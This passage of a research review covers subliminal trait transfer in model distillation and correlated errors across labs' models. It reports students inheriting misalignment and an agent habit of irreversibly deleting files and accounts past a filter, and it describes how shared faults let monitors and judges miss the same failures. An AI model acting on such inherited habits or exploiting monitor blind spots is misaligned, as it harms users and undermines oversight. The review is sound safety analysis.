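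The theorem also allows the effect to be zero. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures, then trained a student to match only the teacher's outputs on handwritten digits. A narrow, simple network picked up 41% of the teacher's confusion rate, but convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, picked up almost none. In a separate test with spare outputs, transfer weakened once training had moved the teacher very far from the starting point it shared with the student. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) likewise find that the exact guarantee fails over many steps, though part of the aligned effect remains.

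The theorem doesn't directly cover the best-known version of the experiment, in which the teacher gets its preference for cats from a system prompt, because the prompt doesn't change the teacher's parameters.

### Where the signal sits

Blank and colleagues offer an explanation that does cover this case. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list to them, known as a steering vector, can shift the model's behaviour. They found that the instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher as it wrote its number sequences, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Without that intervention, training gave the student a similar vector, and cancelling it removed more than half of the student's new behaviour.

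This helps predict which traits will pass to students. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to the original model didn't change its favourite animal, and students didn't acquire those preferences from numbers either. It also suggests why different models rarely pass traits to each other this way. A cat vector makes any model talk about cats, but its side effects on number sequences differ from model to model. Vectors from the OLMo model made it worse at predicting numbers written by a similarly prompted Qwen.

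Schrodi and colleagues instead looked for the signal in the data and identified "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that training on those tokens alone preserved the effect, and ignoring them weakened it. The paper also measured how much more likely each token was under a prompt that gives the model the trait than under neutral prompts. In a typical sequence from an owl-loving teacher, five tokens accounted for 67% of the total difference.

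These accounts are consistent, because a vector that slightly shifts all of a teacher's probabilities will change its choice only where two options were nearly tied. A person checking the data would see one plausible number in place of another.

### Whether the effect is an artefact of LoRA

Most of these experiments fine-tune the student with LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and trains a small add-on:

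$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are thin, and their rank $r$ limits how many independent directions of change the add-on can contain. The constant $\alpha$ sets the add-on's strength.

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning is a by-product of this method. In their wolf experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 1% of replies at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, had no effect. They suggest that at intermediate ranks, the add-on can match the teacher's numbers only in a way that also changes the student's preferences.

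The effect also depended on the prompt. These students had trained with Qwen's standard system prompt, and at rank 32 the figure fell from 50% to 13% when they were tested without it. For cats and eagles, switching on the add-on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect.

Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models, or with plain gradient descent, a simpler training rule than the usual one. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) reported transfer in a small model, Pythia-160M, using full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent together. Plain gradient descent needed a much higher learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

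Training settings probably explain most of this conflict. The best learning rate varies with the rank, so using one rate for all ranks disadvantages some of them. High ranks and full fine-tuning also need far more data. With a suitable rate and hundreds of thousands of different number sequences instead of 10,000, the Qwen model acquires preferences under full fine-tuning too. Calling the effect an artefact is therefore too strong, though LoRA does make it easier to produce. These later results don't contradict the separate finding that the effect depends on prompts, so a safety test with the wrong system prompt could miss an acquired trait.

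Studies also disagree about how much the order of the numbers matters. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random draws that kept only how often each number came up. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Cloud and colleagues' shuffling test used a larger model tuned for conversation, so the signal may take different forms in different models.

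### Hidden transfer of misalignment

Cloud and colleagues found that students could also become misaligned, meaning that they gave harmful or dishonest answers, after training on a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or reasoning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect under several kinds of distillation.

Each teacher was a copy of an ordinary model, fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The student was the original model. For the two methods that use the teacher's text, the teacher answered harmless prompts on many subjects, and a Gemini model removed any answer that still looked misaligned. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B students gave coherent but misaligned answers to medical and sports questions after this training. The original model did so 6.7% of the time and the teachers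 83.3%.

| Training method | Varied harmless prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Teacher's full probabilities on its own text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than SFT with the varied prompts, even though the student never trained on text the teacher wrote. Askin and colleagues also tested deleting misaligned answers from the student's writing before each update. This removed 15% to 20% of the answers but did not reduce the final misalignment.

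The first column may overstate how well hidden the signal was, because slightly bad advice could have passed the Gemini filter. Maths solutions leave much less room for bad advice. The cleanest test used the maths problems' reference solutions, which neither model had written. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token of these solutions, and its misalignment rate rose to 21.8%. An unaltered teacher would have given the same probabilities as the student, leaving it nothing to learn, so the rise must come from the change to the teacher.

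Another comparison found that the choice of teacher affected students' misalignment far more than who had written the text. When a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring supervised students on its own text, 52.8% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 51.7% on text by a model misaligned on sports summaries. When the sports-summary model was the teacher, the figures were 16.4% and 12.8%. Supervision by an aligned teacher also brought misaligned students almost back to normal.

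Askin and colleagues trained with LoRA, so their results don't show how strongly misalignment would pass under full fine-tuning.

Harmful habits can also spread between agents. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a Llama teacher to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as listing directories, and a filter discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or anything similar. Students trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs.

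Part of that increase came from the training format, since students of a teacher trained to prefer reversible actions also changed somewhat. When agents could investigate a problem before acting, this general effect disappeared but the deletion habit remained. In that more realistic test, 33.9% of the students' attempts destroyed something irreversibly, compared with 6.4% of the original model's.

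The filter itself may also have introduced a signal of the bias. It kept only 64 to 245 of each biased teacher's 400 plans but almost all of the control teachers' plans. Removing that many plans can leave an unusual pattern across the remaining set, even if no single plan appears biased.

### Followers with their own base models

If a developer pre-trains its own model and then fine-tunes it on Claude's answers, that model does not share Claude's starting parameters. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect hidden traits to pass to it, and Cloud and colleagues' experiments with different models mostly found no such transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued in August that shared starting parameters are strictly necessary for the transfer.

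Tang and colleagues showed two months later that it isn't. They ran the number experiment on thousands of pairs of small open models and compared each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference. The table shows how many students favoured the target animal more than every control did, and how much more likely those students became to name it.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (points) | Top 5% rose by at least (points) |
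|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 86.1 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 34.9 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 9.4 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 | 30.2 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and data | 37% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 12.2 |
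| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 | 7.6 |

Every row shows more transfer than chance would produce, but unrelated models passed on far less than identical ones. The OLMo rows also show that sharing the random weights from before pre-training helps little, and that starting fine-tuning from the same finished model matters most. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after very long training that damaged the students' general language ability, so a commercial developer would probably see less transfer.

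On-policy distillation passed traits between different models more easily. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, some from different families. But the teacher supplied its probabilities for the whole vocabulary, including the word "bear", so the training signal contained evidence of the trait even though the text didn't. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the loss in a related test that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. A follower that gets only text from a commercial API doesn't receive these probabilities.

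Ordinary prose seems to carry traits between model families better than numbers do. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes transferring a liking for New York City or Ronald Reagan through normal-looking text. In the deletion experiment, Dang and colleagues also found a higher average rate of destructive actions when a Llama teacher trained a Qwen student. Tang and Yen's students came from different families too. Words have similar associations in most models, so a slight bias in word choice can push unrelated students in the same direction, while a bias in random digits affects only a copy of the model that wrote them.

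A trait can also pass through the choice of data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which a model scores existing pairs of better and worse answers by how much a trait-giving prompt strengthens its preference for the better one. Training on the highest-scoring pairs gives the trait to students of other kinds, although the scoring model wrote none of the text. The pairs were deliberately selected for this effect, so the finding doesn't show that ordinary grading also passes on traits. But followers also use stronger models to clean and grade their data, so they have reason to check that data for more than copied phrases.

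When a follower uses its own base model, traits most likely pass through a slight slant in ordinary language. The experiments with numbers are a poor guide to how strong this effect is.

### Where teacher and student share a starting point

Inside a single company, the teacher and student often meet the original condition of descending from the same model. In the method that Ma and colleagues tested, for example, the specialist teachers and the student all descended from one fine-tuned model. This is close to Askin and colleagues' on-policy experiment, except that nobody made the specialists misaligned on purpose. Reinforcement learning could make them misaligned by accident, for instance if a programming specialist learned to pass tests by cheating. Askin and colleagues cite work on realistic training in which filtering out such cheating did not remove the resulting misalignment.

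The condition also holds when a developer downloads an open-weight model and trains it on answers from another version of the same model. For example, it holds for a company that builds on Kimi K2.5's weights and generates its training data with K2.5. It did not hold for Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab pre-trained itself before using K2.5's answers, or for DeepSeek's R1 students, which began as Qwen and Llama models.

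Companies that distil a large model into a smaller one fall in between. Models of different sizes cannot have the same parameters, but a company can train the smaller model on its own teacher's full probabilities, which pass on preferences more readily than text does. The strength of this transfer is hard to predict from size alone. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy tests, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

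Testing a teacher's behaviour isn't enough to predict what it will pass on either. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on invented documents that gave them a preference for bears. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers' preference about as strong, but their students acquired much less of it. Developers may therefore need to examine how a teacher was trained, which they can do with their own models but rarely with a rival's.

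## Whether models distilled from the same teacher fail together

Two models fail independently if finding a fault in one does not raise the probability that the other has it. Models from different companies may not fail independently if they learned from the same teacher, because each may have picked up the same fault from the teacher's outputs.

Suppose five companies each sell a model, and each model has a 10% chance of some hidden fault, such as cheating on tests when the model predicts that nobody will check. In one case, the faults are independent. In the other, all five models learned from one teacher, which has a 10% chance of the fault. Each student has a 60% chance of the fault if the teacher has it and a 4.4% chance if not, so its overall chance is still about 10%.

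| | Independent models | Students of one teacher |
|---|---|---|
| A given model has the fault | 10% | 10% |
| A second model has it, if the first does | 10% | 38% |
| At least one of the five has it | 41% | 28% |
| All five have it | 0.001% | 0.8% |

In both versions, about one model in ten is faulty on average. But with a common teacher the faults tend to occur together, so isolated failures are rarer and a failure of all five models is nearly 800 times as likely. The correlation between two students' faults is 0.31, where 0 means no association and 1 means that either both students have the fault or neither does.

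### How often different companies' models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so researchers look for shared faults in the questions that models get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

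Random choice is a weak baseline, because a good exam question includes a wrong option that tempts people too. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike, even after accounting for company, architecture and size where they had that information.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

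$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would. If both models are 70% accurate on four-option questions, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3, or 52%. If they agree on 76% of questions, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models were only slightly more similar on hard questions than on easy ones, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

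Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where $k$ is the number of models and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation:

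$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

By the same formula, the five students in the opening example would also be worth about 2.2 independent models. The corresponding figure for human annotators in Kohli's study was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Some of these wrong answers may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but 51% of them were "contradiction", which was the right answer for only 16.5% of items overall.

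Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions, with no correlation between any two. If the third fails exactly when the first two both fail or both succeed, all three fail together on 25% of questions. If it fails exactly when only one of the first two does, the three never all fail on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) therefore counted joint failures directly, using 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from pairwise correlations.

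That count probably includes some marking mistakes. The problems were a subset of MATH-500, and in DeepSeek's own tests R1 failed only about 14 of the full 500. It is unlikely that R1 and dozens of other models, some much newer, all failed 17 problems in the subset unless the marking program or the answer key was sometimes wrong.

The highest correlations come from forecasting and are the easiest to misread. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. By this definition, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would depend only on the outcomes. Much of the reported correlation may therefore reflect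 how hard the events were to predict.

Models from different companies also give similar answers to open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 such requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They scored the similarity of answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some phrases matched word for word. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began advertisements for a phone case with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

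Answers to the same request tend to resemble each other more than answers to different ones. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore used a stricter baseline of paired answers that responded to the same request but expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as highly repetitive. Pairs from Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. In a new sample of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river. Neither study collected answers from people, who might also often choose that comparison.

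Together, these studies give good evidence that errors are correlated across models from different companies, though how strongly depends on the task and on how researchers measure it.

### Whether distillation is the cause

Companies' models have much in common besides any shared teacher. They train on many of the same web pages, and some developers buy expert-written examples from the same suppliers. They also use similar methods, such as rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. A false claim on thousands of web pages could cause the same error in every model without any distillation. Flawed test questions can also produce shared failures. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models all failed six of 46 graduate-level science questions, and lists flawed questions among the possible reasons.

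Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models from other developers, partly to prevent distillation from affecting the result. This excludes cases in which a company's small model learned from its own large one, but not distillation between companies, so we can't tell from the study how much distillation contributed.

Comparing models within and across families gives a rough idea of how much a close common origin adds to shared failures. Chen made this comparison with a smaller set of 15 models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) made it for models that answer questions about images, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) made it for models' ability to recognise false statements. The figures from Gorbett and colleagues come from simple classifiers applied to each model's activations.

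| Study and task | Error correlation within a family | Across families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed subjects | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Hidden Clones*, questions about images | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false statements | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Models in one family usually share a developer and much of their training data, yet their errors are only slightly more correlated than those of models from different families. Most of the correlation must therefore come from something shared across the industry. Distillation could contribute, since several companies may train on outputs from the same few teachers, but so could training on the same web data.

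Fortier, Chen and West (2026) give direct evidence in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that pre-training alone can produce similar answers. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they later tested. The model still favoured a particular image for four of the five. When they added one training example that compared time to a sandwich, the model didn't learn the new image and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. They conclude that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens habits from pre-training but doesn't introduce them.

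That conclusion is too strong for distillation, given Fortier and colleagues' own results. Five to seven copies of an unusual metaphor were enough to teach it to the model, and a distillation dataset may contain thousands of examples of a teacher's odd habit. Llama's pre-training text may also have included answers from ChatGPT and other chatbots, which are common on the web. If so, some of the habits that Fortier and colleagues attribute to pre-training may have started in another company's model.

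Kim and colleagues found one pair of models too similar for any of these explanations to account for. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly stated connection between them. A Llama model and a later one built on it matched on only 97%. Training on another model's text would be unlikely to produce so close a match. More likely, one model was a version of the other, or the leaderboard recorded one set of answers twice. In either case, buying both models might have given a customer almost no variety.

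### An experiment that could separate the causes

A researcher could isolate the effect of a common teacher by fine-tuning copies of one base model on different teachers' answers to the same prompts. The researcher would train several students per teacher and check whether two students of the same teacher get more of the same questions wrong than two students of different teachers.

A second base model would make the test more realistic, since many followers pre-train their own. With base models A and B and teachers X and Y, student AX (base model A, teacher X) would share a teacher with BX but not with BY, and a base model with neither. If AX's errors correlated more with BX's than with BY's after correcting for accuracy, the shared teacher would be the likely cause.

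The experiment closest to this question measured style. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which model had written a text. It distinguished Llama's text from Gemma's with 96.5% accuracy. After both base models had trained on the same ChatGPT conversations, its accuracy fell to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They also trained two copies of a Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's. The classifier distinguished these copies with 98.9% accuracy, so the students' style depended much more on the teacher than on the base model.

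*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used the two-by-two design to measure 32 biases that psychologists study in people, such as being swayed by how a question is framed. The study fine-tuned each of two pre-trained models on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other model's. It attributes the biases mainly to pre-training. Instruction data is not always a teacher's output, so this is only indirect evidence about distillation. Together with the study by Sun and colleagues, it suggests that a common teacher may make students sound alike without making their judgement equally alike.

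Tang and Yen's experiment with harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers comes closest to testing misaligned behaviour. Students with unrelated base models shifted in the same direction when they shared a teacher. But Tang and Yen compared how often students made the risky choice, and two students with the same rate may take risks in different situations.

None of these experiments measured whether students of one teacher make the same mistakes. There is some reason to expect that they do, since Liu and colleagues found that the teacher's influence is strongest where a student plans its approach. Two students that learned to plan the same way could start a problem with the same wrong plan.

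### Whether later training makes students diverge

Models distilled from the same teacher diverge because their developers choose different prompts, combine several teachers, and add their own reinforcement learning and safety training. In 97.1% of cases, Sun and colleagues' classifier identified which of five companies' chat models had written a text, although all five had probably learned from many of the same web pages.

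Models trained on identical data would still differ somewhat. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) describes three models of different sizes trained from scratch on the same text. A classifier could tell them apart 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

Random variation in the teacher's answers also makes its students differ from one another. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) proves this for linear regression, a simple statistical model. If each student learns from a separate noisy sample of the teacher's answers, the disagreement between students grows in proportion to the variance of the noise. But the students' estimates still vary around the teacher's own, so all of them inherit the teacher's consistent errors even though their random errors differ.

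Later training can reduce a shared fault if it targets that fault. Tang and Yen's preference training made students of the harm-accepting teacher safer but didn't fully remove the teacher's influence. In the opening example, suppose each company's later training independently removes half of the faults inherited from the teacher. The chance that all five models have the fault then falls from 0.8% to 0.02%, which is still about 150 times the chance for five independent models with the same reduced fault rate.

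If the five companies don't work independently, they may all miss the same fault, for example because they use the same safety dataset or the same model to grade answers. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which suggests that current post-training doesn't reliably make models more different.

### What a shared fault would mean in use

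If only one company's model has a fault, customers can switch to another, and testers can notice that it behaves differently from its rivals. Neither is possible if all the leading models share the fault. The behaviour would look normal when testers compared them, and a situation that triggers it could affect many businesses at once. Open-weight students can spread the fault further when other models are trained on their outputs.

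Kim and colleagues simulated a milder version of this in hiring. Each firm ranked applicants with a language model and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model from a set of 20, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, so the figure includes justified rejections as well as shared errors. But an applicant whom one model undervalued would have had little chance of a different result at another firm.

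A common teacher has one advantage for safety. In the opening example, finding the fault in one model raises the probability that another has it from 10% to 38%, so investigators would know which models to check next. They can do this only if developers disclose which teachers they used.

Shared faults also make one model less reliable as a check on another. Suppose a monitor always misses a fault it has itself. In the opening example, the chance that both the working model and its monitor are faulty is 1% if they are independent and 3.8% if they share a teacher.

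Most of the existing evidence comes from models that grade answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of a larger Llama model's. The Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

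Distillation can create this kind of favouritism. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same base model on 30,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, then had the teachers judge the students. GPT-4o and Gemini each favoured their own student, with a bias score of 24% for students built on Mistral and 28% for those built on Qwen. The score would be 24% if, for example, each student won 62% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other. The bias was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect depends on the pair of teachers. The scores also measure only preferences between answers, and a judge that prefers its student's style may still notice dangerous behaviour.

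Choosing a monitor from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models both accept a false statement. If they wrongly accept false statements at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

When two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false statement 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving one model's error rate instead reduces it to 6.3%. In tests, pairing models from different families lowered the rate from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and slightly raised it with another. A more accurate monitor may therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different family.

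Gorbett and colleagues also tested a way to find shared errors without knowing the right answers. They showed two models a statement and its opposite, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this method caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors on three of the test sets. It misses errors when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, and a disposition acquired from a common teacher could be consistent in this way.
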